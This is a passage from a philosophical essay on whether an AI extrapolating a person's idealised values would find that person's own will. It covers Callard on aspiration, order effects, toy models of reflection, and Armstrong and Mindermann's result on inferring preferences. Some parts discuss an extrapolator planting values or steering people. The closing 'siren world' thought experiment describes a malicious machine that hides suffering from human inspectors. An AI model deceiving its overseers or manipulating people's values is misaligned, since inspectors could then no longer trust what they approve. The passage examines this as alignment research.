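Economists have had a similar argument about what people really prefer. Experiments show that people's choices often depend on details that seem irrelevant, such as the wording or arrangement of the options. Many economists treat this as error and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Critics call this preference purification. In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that it relies on a doubtful picture of human beings, in which an inner rational agent with consistent preferences is trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

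Suppose a man takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is. He knows how both taste and how each affects his weight. He may want whichever he sees first, and that breaks no rule of logic. If an economist removed every error from his reasoning, his preference might still change with the display.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended purification by replying that economists can correct for people's mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. That seems right when someone can identify the mistake independently. If a woman with a nut allergy orders a cake without knowing it contains nuts, a waiter can see her mistake without a theory of her inner self. But the man at the counter has no false belief to correct. An economist who says the man "really" prefers fruit needs other evidence, and is probably relying on a view about what is good for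 him.

### Aspiration as a person's own work

If people make some of their values, it should be possible to explain how. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) begins with a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. Suppose a woman who is indifferent to classical music comes to love it. If her new love follows from values she already had, she has only worked out what they implied. If not, it seems to have come from chance or from other people. Either way, she does not seem to have created the value herself.

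Callard discusses a man who had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager. Under pressure from his parents he went into computing and then banking, but he finally left Wall Street for clown school. He needed courage, but he did not have to learn what he wanted. An extrapolator could perhaps have found this wish in him at any point. The woman who is learning to love music has no such wish for an extrapolator to find. She is engaged in what Callard calls aspiration. She has an inkling that there is something worth hearing, and she goes to concerts and takes classes to find out what it is.

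Callard answers the dilemma by reversing the usual relation between the earlier self and the later one. In aspiration, the later self sets the standard, whereas other theories treat the earlier self as the authority, much as a person's promise binds them later. When a string quartet bores the woman, she treats her boredom as a failure to hear what a music lover would hear. Her old values do not imply the new one, but she does not acquire it by accident, because she has been working towards it. No cause has to run backwards in time, because her present desires lead to the later self, which only supplies the standard for judging them.

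Callard's account of help counts against having a machine extrapolate the woman's later self so that she can skip the ten years of concerts, even if that later self sets the standard. Teachers and friends can assist an aspirant, but they cannot do the work for her. A patient can leave the medical knowledge to her doctor because she already knows that she wants a cure, but an aspirant is not yet sure that she wants the value, and coming to understand it is what she is trying to do. She needs her helpers less and less, like a child learning to ride a bicycle.

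So a machine that told the woman she would love the quartets in ten years would only be giving her a forecast, and she might believe it and still be bored. A machine that altered her brain to make her love them would be doing what Lena's technician did. A simulation of her that attended the concerts, got bored and persisted for ten simulated years is harder to judge. If the simulation was a person, somebody would have done the work, but it would be the woman's own work only if the simulation was her. The actual woman would still hear nothing in the music. At best, the machine would have found a value that she could acquire, and it could use what it had learned to teach her.

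People can own values they did not work for. Callard grants that other people manage much of a child's early ethical development, and that a single accidental experience can sometimes explain a later change. Aspiration is therefore one way to come to own a value, and the lack of such work does not prove that a value is alien. On Callard's account, though, Joe is poorly placed to aspire to galaxy Joe's patterns of light, because aspiration has to start from some inkling of what is good about them and he has none.

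### The same doubt in AI research

Some AI researchers now reject the idea that a machine should look for a hidden goal. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, call Yudkowsky's proposal perhaps the purest version of that idea. They object that it attributes all moral disagreement to misunderstanding, too little thought, or impulses that people's better selves would reject. In their view, people can disagree about fundamental values and still live together, because norms, courts and legislatures keep their conflicts under control. This is a claim about societies, and it does not show that Fred lacks a hidden will of his own, because every member of a society could have settled values even if the society had no common goal.

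In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) argue that individuals form preferences in new situations by reflecting, and rarely have them already formed and ready to be extracted. In their first study, 21 people judged whether a computer-controlled character picking apples was behaving respectfully. A language model asked each person about a few examples, guessed which features mattered to them and suggested others. The participants used twelve different features in total, and only two of them relied on exactly the same set. A model that used these conversations predicted people's judgments with 68% accuracy, adjusted for the uneven mix of cases, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. In a second study, in which nine people judged dilemmas for driverless cars, the corresponding accuracies were 65% and 53%.

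These small studies do not settle whether the values were made or found. Participants talked to the system before making the judgments used to test the models, and by then several had changed their definition of respect because of its suggestions. The dialogue may have brought out what they already thought, or it may have helped create the opinions that the model then predicted. Blair and colleagues describe reflection as turning "latent values" into concrete preferences, which suggests that the values existed in some form beforehand.

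In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) call for AI systems that support "user-authored" forms of flourishing. They distinguish guidance that people consent to from goals that experts impose. A person who consents authorises the system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher goals. This works well for someone who wants to stop smoking. But someone who has not yet decided what her higher goals are cannot let the system decide for her and still be the author of the result.

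### Whether anyone can choose wrongly

Some mistakes are still easy to explain if choice settles what a person values, although that view seems to imply that nobody can choose wrongly. Alfred would be making a mistake if he devoted his life to the robot's happiness. Suppose Greenie once had equally good reasons to become a biologist or an investor, and she committed herself to biology. Her idealised selves now have to take account of that commitment and what she would lose by breaking it. If none of them would still choose investment, switching would be a mistake, even though investment was once a reasonable option.

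Fred is a harder case. On a bad evening, he understands his hatred of Steve and knows exactly what murder would involve. He is tired of hoping to hate nobody, and decides to give up that hope. Other people can say that murder is wrong and can stop him. But if his choice creates the standard, they cannot say that he has betrayed his own will. Someone who thinks the idealised self speaks for Fred can say that he has, if the idealised Fred would reject the murder.

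One response is that such choices are neither right nor wrong, just as it would be odd to call someone's taste in food infallible. But people do not usually feel that way about how to live. If Joe had to choose between the puppies and the patterns of light, he would hope he wasn't making a terrible mistake. The philosopher who imagined him accepts that this is puzzling. He thinks such a choice differs from picking one of two identical bales of hay because the person is not indifferent. That may be so, but people can care very much about a choice and still choose badly.

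Callard's account leaves more room for error, because an aspirant is trying to learn something. If the woman gives up after one dull concert, she may have missed what she was trying to hear. But a young man may also work hard to become a ruthless gangster. He is still too soft-hearted by the standard of the gangster he hopes to be, and he can't use that standard to decide whether to become a gangster at all.

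The view is more plausible if choice settles only what a person's existing values leave open. Greenie could then choose between biology and investment, but Fred could not cancel years of hope in one evening. This explains how someone can choose wrongly, but only if some values are already there to be found. An extrapolator could report those values and leave the rest to the person. It would first have to know which values were settled, and one way to find out is to vary the extrapolation procedure and see which values stay the same.

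## Whether small changes in the process lead to different values

Very few values might stay the same if an extrapolator varied its procedure. A commenter called Marcello raised this worry in 2008, during Yudkowsky's series of posts about the nature of morality. Marcello saw no particular reason to expect an extrapolation to be coherent, because tiny accidents could have large effects. For example, a person's mood on hearing a set of arguments "could influence which of the arguments you came to trust". She would then judge later arguments by the ones she already trusted.

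Mara would be an example of this, because her idealised self cares most about prosperity if she studies economics first and about old communities if she studies history first. Her extrapolation could avoid most of the faults that critics have found so far. Nobody drugs her, everything she reads is true, and she remains recognisably human. But if the difference were entirely due to a headache on the afternoon she read a particular essay, an outcome presented as Mara's will would partly reflect the headache.

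### A fixed question with several answers

Yudkowsky discussed the problem in the comments under another post in the series, *Morality as Fixed Computation*. The post describes two calculators. Given 2 + 3, one works out the sum. The other works out what it is about to display, so any number it displays is correct. Yudkowsky thinks people resemble the first calculator because they have a fixed question about what is right, which is far too complicated for them to write down, and they can get the answer wrong.

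This seems to help with the problem the headache raises. If the question Mara is trying to answer is fixed, the headache can make her answer it badly but can't change the correct answer, as it would if any end point of reflection counted as her will.

However, Yudkowsky includes in the question how a person's values respond to arguments. Some arguments change what people want for its own sake, and some change what they accept as an argument. He grants that this process need not lead to a single system of values, because it is "at least possible" that hearing things in different orders would send people into "distinct attractors" (states that a process settles into from many starting points). Mara's fixed question might therefore have two answers, neither of them mistaken.

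In the discussion, the philosopher Toby Ord asked about small steps that lead a person to values she would have rejected at the start. Yudkowsky called that progress, and remarked that parts of modern civilisation might horrify the ancient Greeks. His answer is reasonable when there is only one path of change, but it doesn't help Mara, because each of her idealised selves could call her own path progress and the other a loss.

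Yudkowsky thought the order of arguments mattered little when one person tells another a true fact. He worried more about a superintelligent machine that could search through enormous numbers of sequences. Ten arguments can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and twenty in more than two quintillion. In *The Meaning of Right*, he had already written that nobody has the computing power to search all the arguments that might move them. He proposed that a machine consider all the sequences together and look for coherence in the results, rather than pick one best path.

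Another participant asked which kinds of change the process would allow, and whether hitting somebody with an iron rod would count as an argument. The same participant asked whether being dead and gradually decaying would count as coherent. Every human life ends that way if followed for long enough, whatever order the person heard the arguments in. Agreement between routes therefore means little until somebody has decided which routes to include, and Yudkowsky accepted that even his preference for learning facts over taking drugs was a moral judgment.

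### Toy models of changing one's mind

A number x between −1 and 1 can represent Mara's stance. At 1 she cares only about prosperity, and at −1 only about keeping old communities together. Each round of reflection replaces x with a new number according to some rule. Simple rules can show different ways reflection might behave, although real values are not single numbers and nobody has measured such a rule in a person.

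In the easiest case, reflection leads to the same place from everywhere:

x becomes 0.5x + 0.3

Each round halves Mara's distance from 0.6. If she starts at −1, she moves to −0.2, then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. If she starts at 1, she moves to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65. After ten rounds, the gap between the two paths shrinks from 2 to about 0.002. A headache in the third round would soon stop mattering, so an extrapolator could safely ignore it.

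It is less clear that the result would be Mara's own, because the 0.6 comes entirely from the rule and her starting stance has no effect on it. If the rule subtracted 0.3 instead of adding it, everyone would end at −0.6. The constant might represent some lasting concern of Mara's, which would make the result hers after all. But it might also represent a reading list that the extrapolator chose, and then every route would lead to a value the extrapolator had planted.

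Now suppose that reflection strengthens whatever leaning she already has:

x becomes 1.5x − 0.5x³

Stances of exactly −1, 0 and 1 do not change. From any other stance, Mara moves towards 1 if she started above zero and towards −1 if below. Starting at 0.01, she reaches about 0.08 after five rounds, 0.53 after ten and 0.9996 after fourteen. Starting at −0.01, she reaches the same numbers with minus signs. The two ranges of starting points are called basins of attraction, meaning that all the stances in each range move towards the same end point.

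This is close to what Marcello feared, but it happens only near zero. Mara ends at 1 whether she starts at 0.3 or 0.9. If people's starting stances were spread evenly between −1 and 1, a passing mood that shifted them by up to 0.01 could change the outcome for only 1% of people. A gloom that took 0.01 off Mara's stance after every round would move her into the other basin from any start between 0 and about 0.02. Once she had reached 1, even a loss of 0.1 in every round would lower her only to about 0.88, and she would return to 1 when the gloom lifted.

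An extrapolator could find the doubtful cases by rerunning the process from slightly different starting points. It would also have to choose when to record people's values. A reader of *Morality as Fixed Computation* asked whether the machine should do this once, when somebody switches it on, or keep updating the record as people change. The choice makes no difference for a Mara at 0.9, but a Mara at 0.01 could get a different will from one day to the next.

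When Mara is not on the boundary, the result of this rule has a better claim to be her own than the result of the rule that sends everyone to 0.6, because it depends on where she began. An extrapolation needs some sensitivity to the person it starts from, but it shouldn't be sensitive to things about her that she would regard as noise. A commenter on *The Meaning of Right* asked how anyone could tell a value that belongs to a person's deeper moral computation from an ordinary bias. The effect of a headache is easy to classify as a bias, but a lifelong gloomy temperament might be either a bias or part of Mara.

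Finally, the order of the arguments can matter even if the starting point doesn't. Let argument A, for prosperity, move Mara halfway to 1, and let argument B, for old communities, move her halfway to −1:

A: x becomes x/2 + 1/2

B: x becomes x/2 − 1/2

If Mara starts at 0 and hears A, she moves to 0.5, and B then takes her to −0.25. If she hears B first, she moves to −0.5 and then to 0.25. The arguments are the same in both cases, but she ends up leaning towards whichever she heard last. If she hears each argument five times, she ends at about 0.94 when all the Bs come first and about −0.94 when all the As do. In both cases, less than a thousandth of her original stance remains.

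More reflection does not settle the matter. If Mara keeps hearing A and B in turn, her view ends up alternating between one third and minus one third, so her final view depends on when the extrapolator stops.

Someone could fairly object that the order of her studies matters only because this Mara is too impressed by the last thing she heard. An extrapolator could have her write both arguments down and weigh them together, which seems a harmless improvement. But the order could still matter, because what she studies first can change the standard by which she weighs what comes later. If the economics course convinced her that only measurable benefits count, the history she read afterwards would have little effect, however carefully she kept her notes.

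### Sensitivity and chaos

People often call any process chaotic if a small cause can have a large effect. In the strict sense, a chaotic process is sensitive at nearly every starting point, and none of the rules above is like that. Here is one that is:

x becomes 1 − 2x²

Two Maras who start at 0.1 and 0.101 are still close after five rounds, at about 0.998 and 0.995. After eleven rounds they are at 0.59 and −0.99. Much the same would happen almost wherever they started, and neither would ever settle. Under the rule with two basins, by contrast, most pairs of neighbouring Maras end up together.

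If human reflection were chaotic, a more intelligent extrapolator would not solve the problem. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of artificial intelligence, explains that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict if it is even slightly uncertain about the starting state. General statistics may still be predictable. Under the rule above, for instance, Mara would spend about 29% of her time within 0.1 of one extreme or the other. But that would be true of nearly everyone who followed the rule, so we could not use it to learn what Mara in particular wants.

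An extrapolator that knew Mara's starting state perfectly could still predict the wrong values if it had the rule slightly wrong. Frigg and colleagues (2014) call this structural model error, meaning that a model changes over time differently from the thing it represents. They warn that even the slightest error of this kind matters for nonlinear models, in which effects need not be proportional to their causes. The rule with two basins is nonlinear. If Mara starts at −0.01, she will end near −1, but an extrapolator whose version of the rule adds 0.01 too much in each round will predict that she ends near 1.

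Repeated runs might not reveal the mistake. With the faulty rule, every start above about −0.02 leads to the same wrong answer, so an extrapolator that tried a dozen starts between −0.015 and 0.015 would find complete agreement. This would show only that its model of Mara is stable. Looking for coherence among simulated selves protects her from accidents of mood or reading order, but not from an error that all the simulations share.

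Sensitivity to small changes would also make people easier to steer. If Mara's stance were near zero, someone who knew it and the rule could decide her final values with a push too small for her to notice.

### Acting only where the results agree

Yudkowsky replied to Marcello that a machine should act only where coherence exists. Arbital's later version of the proposal includes this condition, so the machine does what people would want only to the extent that most of them, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things. For one person, the test would be whether most of her possible idealised selves would predictably want the same things.

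The Maras who heard the two arguments in different orders ended at 0.25 and −0.25. Averaging them would give 0, a stance neither holds. Yudkowsky's approach is to look for what they have in common, and both are far from the extremes. The extrapolation could therefore show that Mara would not sacrifice every old community to prosperity, or all prosperity to old communities. But under this approach, she would have no extrapolated preference about which should come first when they conflict.

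This is a real concession about ownership, because the claim now covers only the part of Mara's will that stays the same whichever route the process takes, rather than a complete will of her own that a good enough procedure could work out. That part may be small, and almost everybody may share it. All of Mara's idealised selves would object to a machine that turned her into paperclips, but so would nearly anyone's. Sometimes what a person's idealised selves agree on is more personal, as with Greenie, whose idealised selves would all still want to protect the environment.

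Sceptics doubt that the routes agree on much. In a later online argument about Marcello's objection, a defender of extrapolation told one sceptic to hand over all the money in his bank account, since he apparently had no coherent preferences. The sceptic replied that he wanted to keep it whether or not he would endorse that wish on reflection, because his present self was guiding his actions, not an idealised future version of him. The defender had a point, because people have some preferences that they expect to survive reflection and some views about how to reflect. But the sceptic's reply shows only that his actual self has firm wishes, not that his idealised selves would agree about anything difficult.

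A person's idealised selves might agree less the further the extrapolation goes. *CEV*, a post about the tension between coherence and extrapolation, makes this argument about different people. A fundamentalist Christian, a strong Marxist and an extreme libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way. Their ideologies make more difference to how they vote, and the most difference to how they would design a universe if they had complete power. One person's idealised selves could diverge in the same way. Two versions of Mara might both help a neighbour move house but plan very different cities.

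One commenter on the post replied that an extrapolator can imagine people living in particular situations, where slogans count for less, instead of asking them for a grand plan. Another argued that social life makes people's behaviour converge quickly but their values much more slowly. If that is right, picturing Mara in concrete situations would produce more agreement about what she does than about what she ultimately cares about.

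The post suggests finding what people agree on first and extrapolating afterwards, but the order can change the result. Suppose Mara's stance is 0.03 on good mornings and −0.01 on bad ones, and she follows the rule with two basins. If the extrapolator averages her moods first, it gets 0.01, which grows to 1. If it extrapolates first, it gets 1 and −1 and finds no agreement. Averaging first gives a firm answer but hides how finely balanced she is, since a stance of −0.04 on bad mornings would have given an equally firm −1.

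A more modest idea is to stop the extrapolation early. The extrapolator might imagine Mara twice as intelligent, with ten times as much information and time to think. Reflection on that scale might move her steadily in one direction even if it has no single end point. Stopping early would also keep the idealised self closer to the actual one. However, somebody would still have to choose where to stop, as with Joe's thousand years of thought.

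### A random draw from honest procedures

Another participant, under the name orthonormal, accepted that reflection might have many possible end points. In orthonormal's example, a thousand simulated copies of the AI researcher Paul Christiano live together comfortably and without ageing while they discuss what a machine should do with the universe. The machine acts once a large majority of the copies supports a workable plan. Slightly different versions of this set-up might lead to very different futures. Orthonormal would still think it a pretty good outcome if one version were picked at random and carried out honestly. The fact that there are many possible answers doesn't make a universe of paperclips as good as any of them.

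This is a good reply to the view that sensitivity makes extrapolation worthless, since a chance pick among excellent outcomes is still excellent. But it defends the outcome as good, and nearly gives up the claim that the outcome would be the person's own will. If chance decides whether Mara's money goes to new factories or old villages, she may be content with either, but the result doesn't show which she wanted. She could make the result hers in a weaker sense by agreeing to the lottery beforehand, as friends do when they toss a coin to choose a film.

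The reply also works only if every possible draw is acceptable. That may be true of factories and villages. But if some honest-looking procedures led Fred to give up his hatred and others led him to murder Steve, nobody would want to leave the choice to chance. Orthonormal can exclude the murderous procedures only by appealing to a standard independent of the draw. The reply also relies on the word "honestly" to exclude procedures that plant values, and there is still no agreed test for those.

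### Simulated reasoners and professional philosophers

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky hoped that two people who disagree might be much closer if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think, but he acknowledged that they might not be. A commenter asked whether people are built to reach agreement after enough discussion, or only to expect that they will. One can similarly ask whether two routes of reflection would lead one person to the same values, or whether the person would only expect them to.

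Computer models offer a little evidence. Reflective equilibrium is a state in which someone's general principles and particular judgments fit together. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun formally modeled how someone might reach it. Their simulated reasoner starts with some commitments and looks for a systematic theory that fits them well. It then adjusts its commitments to fit the theory better, without moving too far from the original ones. It repeats these steps until nothing changes.

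Andreas Freivogel used this model in *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023) to see whether reasoners who began with different views would come to agree. Reflection increased agreement but did not bring them all to the same position. This result falls between those of the rule that sends everyone to 0.6 and the chaotic rule. Freivogel concludes that reflection can justify more than one view, but not just any view.

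The requirement to stay near the original commitments matters to whether the final view is still the person's own, because it ties that view to where the simulated reasoner started. Relaxing the requirement might well produce more agreement, but partly because the reasoners had given up more of what they once believed. The model also leaves out moods, so it can't show how much a headache would change someone's final view.

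Experiments on people are more worrying. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman presented moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Some scenarios were trolley problems, which philosophers often use to discuss whether it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. In one version, a bystander can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley towards one person, and in another by pushing a man into its path. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as the other groups'. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

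The effect on principles matters more for Marcello's objection. If the order changed only someone's opinion of one trolley case, the difference might soon disappear. But a philosopher who adopts a different principle because of the order may then apply that principle to many other cases, so a small accident could have a large effect.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case or other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording on their judgments. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue, or who claimed expertise in it.

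These results count against the assumption that careful people reach the same view whichever way they approach a question. They don't show that the philosophers ended up with different values, because an enforced pause in a questionnaire allows very little reflection and the effects may have faded within a week. A better test would present the arguments to different groups in different orders and question the same people repeatedly over months. If the gap between the groups closed, human reflection would look more like the rule that sends everyone to 0.6, and if it widened, people would look more like Mara near zero.

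### What to do when the results scatter

Under Yudkowsky's original proposal, the machine must not guess when spread and muddle become too great. In its early stages, it should instead leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or go through a controlled shutdown. If humanity's volition proves too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the attempt must fail "visibly and safely".

Before that point, spread and distance weaken a recommendation to do something much faster than a warning against it. An 80% chance that people's remote future selves will prize cheesecake may be a poor reason to fill lives with it now, but Yudkowsky thinks it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. The machine also needs less agreement to keep people out of a narrow range of futures than to steer them into one.

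The asymmetry makes sense when the warning keeps options open. If half of Mara's idealised selves treasure old communities, an extrapolator should not turn her into a conservationist, but it does have a reason to warn her against selling her family's last house in the village, because she could never buy it back. But a refusal can also close off options. If she needs the money to start a business this year, the idealised selves who care about prosperity lose something when she keeps the house. And if she has to answer a buyer by Friday, leaving the question open past then has the same effect as refusing the offer.

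Some defenders of extrapolation object that the procedure might return no answer. They say the result should be at least as good as acting on the person's present preferences, and that no answer is worse. Others reply that a machine that shuts down hasn't taken those preferences away, so Mara can still muddle along with her own unextrapolated mind, as people always have. This reply seems right about ownership, since when her idealised selves cannot settle a question, the only wishes that are definitely hers are the ones she has now.

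The extrapolator could also tell Mara what it found. One suggestion is that if a person would reach different conclusions from different starting conditions, the extrapolator should explain which conditions lead to which conclusions, and why. Mara might learn that the order of her studies would decide what she cared about most, and she could take that into account before enrolling. But the explanation would be another argument, and the order in which the extrapolator described the two routes could also influence her.

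## Whether the extrapolating system puts in values of its own

Before an extrapolator can tell Mara anything, it has to work out what she values now, decide which parts of her to improve, give the improved Mara some sort of life in which to reflect, and turn her conclusions into a recommendation. Each step requires assumptions that Mara has not supplied. Even an honest extrapolator has to make them, and may not notice that it has, while a dishonest one could use them to plant values in her.

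### One cup of tea and three sets of wants

A host offers Fred tea or coffee, and Fred takes the tea. Three explanations fit what the host saw. The obvious one is that Fred wants tea and knows how to get it. But he might want coffee and have an odd defect that makes him always do the opposite of what would satisfy him. Or he might want nothing, and reach for the tea with no more purpose than a river has in running downhill.

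Watching Fred for longer would not help, because the host can adjust each explanation to fit any new pattern, such as tea on weekdays and coffee on Sundays. Asking him would not help either, because speech is also behaviour. If Fred always acted against his wants, he would say he'd love some tea when he wanted coffee.

This is the simplest case of a general result that Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved about machines that infer what people want from what they do. They divide any explanation of behaviour into two parts. The reward function R scores each action by how much the person wants it. The planner p turns those scores into actions, and contains all of the person's skill and all of their mistakes. An explanation fits if the two together produce the person's actual behaviour, π:

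p(R) = π

In the first explanation of Fred's single choice, tea scores 1 and coffee scores 0, and the planner picks the option with the higher score. In the second, tea scores −1 and coffee scores 0, and the planner picks the option with the lower score, which is again tea. In the third, both score 0, and the planner picks tea whatever the scores are.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who can already predict everything the person will ever do. Even then, behaviour alone can't rule out any set of wants, because whatever the person does, some planner would turn those wants into that behaviour. A helper in this position can't play safe, since whatever it does, it falls short on some set of wants by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

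### What simplicity adds

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data, would not rule out the three odd-looking explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and by this measure the three are among the simplest available. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce Fred's behaviour, and these contain hardly anything else. A sensible explanation, in which Fred loves his family, plans badly and loses his temper when he is tired, probably has to contain much more.

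Every sensible explanation of Fred's behavior has a counterpart that reverses both his wants and his way of acting on them. The reversal takes little more than two minus signs, so simplicity is no basis for deciding whether Fred loves his family or loathes them and always fails to act on that loathing.

The proofs show that the odd explanations and the mirror images are simple, but it is a conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture by pointing to how much detail a full account of human error would need. It would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results also require a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right explanation of Fred had the shortest code.

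The theorem also doesn't show that Fred has no values, or that nobody could find them. An extrapolator that could examine his brain would have more evidence than one that only watched him, and might find no mechanism that reverses his wants. It would still need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, in this case about which brain processes count as wanting and which count as blundering. They are fairly hopeful, because a few good assumptions and enough data might be sufficient.

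### Whose assumptions

Fred's friends make these assumptions easily and mostly agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some beliefs about what people want and how they make mistakes, and that they did not learn these beliefs by observing one another. These shared beliefs give some reason to trust the friends' judgment about the tea.

In Yudkowsky's story, Fred plans to murder Steve. Fred may want Steve dead and be pursuing that goal competently, or he may want to hate nobody, in which case his hatred is a fault in his planning, like a bad memory. His behaviour is the same under both explanations, including everything he says about his hopes. An extrapolator that treats the hatred as a fault will remove it, while one that treats it as a want will keep it and help Fred pursue it more effectively. Yudkowsky tells the reader which explanation is right, but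 the extrapolator won't have that information.

People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people gave different answers about which choice was rational in a gambling puzzle. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. In another study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an account of someone's values and errors also carries information about whoever wrote it, including their culture, personality and recent history. An extrapolator's account of Fred's values and errors would therefore be partly about the extrapolator, even before any extrapolation began.

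The same assumptions affect whether anyone would notice a planted value. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine may be manipulating or overriding a person's preferences when it pushes them into situations where they act very badly by the standard of their own wants. This test is useful, but it requires knowing the person's wants first. If Fred wanted nothing, as in the third explanation of the tea, he could not act badly by that standard, so the test would not detect any manipulation.

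### Deciding what to improve

Even if the extrapolator somehow describes Fred's present values correctly, it still has to make him wiser and more intelligent, and there may be more than one way to do that.

Researchers disagree about whether intelligence has a neat theory. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute, Richard Ngo coined the phrase "realism about rationality" in 2018 for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like biological fitness. Physicists can define momentum in one short equation, but nobody can do that for an animal's fitness, which depends on its whole body and surroundings. If intelligence is like momentum, there may be a correct way to give Fred more of it, but if it is like fitness, there is no single correct way and somebody has to choose how to do it.

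The choice of which part of Fred's mind to treat as Fred can decide what he ends up wanting. Psychologists sometimes compare the mind to a rider on an elephant, where the rider is slow, conscious reasoning and the elephant is everything fast and automatic. An extrapolator that identifies Fred with the rider will strengthen his considered belief that hatred never justifies killing, and that belief will probably outweigh his hatred of Steve. Another might treat the elephant as the real Fred and the rider as mostly a source of excuses for it. The resulting Fred could hate Steve as much as before and be much better at justifying it. Either result could accurately be described as a more intelligent Fred.

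Inconsistent values raise a similar problem. One view is that a contradiction in someone's values would wreck their thinking if their mind grew large enough, so an extrapolator should remove it first. Another is that a very intelligent mind could be as inconsistent as a human one. On that view, a person might reasonably keep two conflicting values, much as people put up with conflicting tastes in food. An extrapolator that removes Fred's contradictions before expanding his mind has already adopted the first view.

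A critic of Yudkowsky's proposal raises the more basic question of what in a person could become wise. A robot vacuum cleaner has a clear goal, a map of the house and a method of planning, so it should be easy to extrapolate. With a map of the whole Earth and a better planning method, it would set out to vacuum the planet. These changes would make it more capable but would not give it any perspective on its goal of cleaning floors.

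A man who has spent his life conforming to the customs of his home town might, if he became wiser, see that they are useful but not the most important thing in life. If he only gained knowledge and cleverness, he might conform even more exactly. To predict the wiser man, an extrapolator would need to find whatever in him is capable of that growth, and the critic thinks that nobody has a theory of what it is. Without one, the extrapolator may treat the man like the vacuum cleaner. If it supplied the wider perspective itself, that perspective would be a planted value, however wise it sounded.

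### Specifying a procedure instead of values

Yudkowsky hoped to avoid putting the programmers' values into a machine by giving it a procedure to follow instead of a list of what is good. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) doubts that a procedure keeps those values out. He mainly argues against any attempt to write down human values as a fixed formal object and have a machine optimise it. He then considers a reply from philosophers who think that people construct moral truths by reasoning. If they are right, programmers could encode the method and leave the content open.

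Spizzirri answers that somebody has to specify the method too. Philosophers who favour construction disagree radically about what it would produce, and we can't tell from how people behave which of them is right. Like Carlsmith, he thinks people's own views about procedure can't settle it, because those views conflict too. He adds that the same method might give different results once AI systems have changed the world people reason in.

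His conclusion applies only to closed specifications, ones that no longer change in response to what they govern. Yudkowsky's formula is not obviously closed, since it lets the procedure rewrite itself as people would wish. But the first version still determines what counts as a wish to rewrite it. If that version ignores Fred's elephant, the elephant won't influence the second.

A procedure may still put fewer of its designer's values into a person than a list of values would. A rule that Fred must check his facts puts much less of the programmer into him than a rule that he must forgive Steve. One defence of adding such layers is that each can remove some of the designer's mistakes if it is given enough good information about people. That seems right, and it makes planted values a matter of degree, though Spizzirri's argument shows that there are always some.

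### Choosing a life for the idealised self

An idealised self needs something to reflect on. *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post on teaching machines what people care about, makes the generous assumption that researchers can give a person an invented past, place them in a simulation of any complexity and record how they behave. Researchers would then never run short of data. But if they give Fred memories of twenty years as a prison guard, he may well have different values in the simulation, and his behaviour there would be evidence of the guard's values rather than his own.

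The extrapolator could leave Fred's real memories alone and add experiences only from today onwards. That would avoid the false past, but somebody must still choose among the possible futures, and Mara's reading list showed how much that choice can matter.

Another proposal lets the person help choose. The machine first learns only how Fred would like his life to go while he works out what he values. He might ask for a safe place to think, people to talk to, and nobody pushing him hard in any direction. The machine then learns his values only from lives that go that way. This assumes that Fred is right about how he wants to reflect, though he may be wrong about anything else. That is a better assumption than most, but the person who proposed it admitted that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go. Part of his reason for not wanting a machine to manipulate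 him was that he did not know how to let one argue with him safely.

Even if Fred chose his life, he would live it in a world that somebody else had built. For example, researchers who believe in astrology might build a simulated world and keep adjusting it until the planets affect people's lives the way the researchers believe real planets do. A person who reflects in that world for centuries will become certain of astrology, which is true there.

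A designer's ordinary beliefs about people are harder to spot than astrology. Suppose the designers of Mara's simulation think village life is lonely, so the simulated villagers keep to themselves. The idealised Mara moves to an old village, finds nobody to talk to, and comes to care more about prosperity. The designers' mistaken belief about villages has changed her values, even though she reasoned well from her own experience and nobody told her what to value. The designers may not even have had an opinion on whether old communities matter.

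### Searching for an outcome the person would approve

The extrapolator then has to get an answer from the idealised self. It would normally use what she wants and ignore what she dreams about, although both are states of her mind. The critic who described the vacuum cleaner asks what justifies the difference. Most people would answer that a person endorses her wants but not her dreams. That may be a good answer, but it is also an assumption about persons. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, for example, does not endorse all of her wants.

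The next difficulty arises when the extrapolator searches possible outcomes for the one the person would most approve of. In a thought experiment that introduces the problem, a malicious machine must show people honest plans for future worlds and will carry out whichever plan they accept. It can choose only which worlds to show them. It therefore designs a siren world, which looks irresistible on inspection but contains terrible suffering wherever the inspectors will not look. The machine has plenty of room to hide the suffering because any inspection is much simpler than a whole world.

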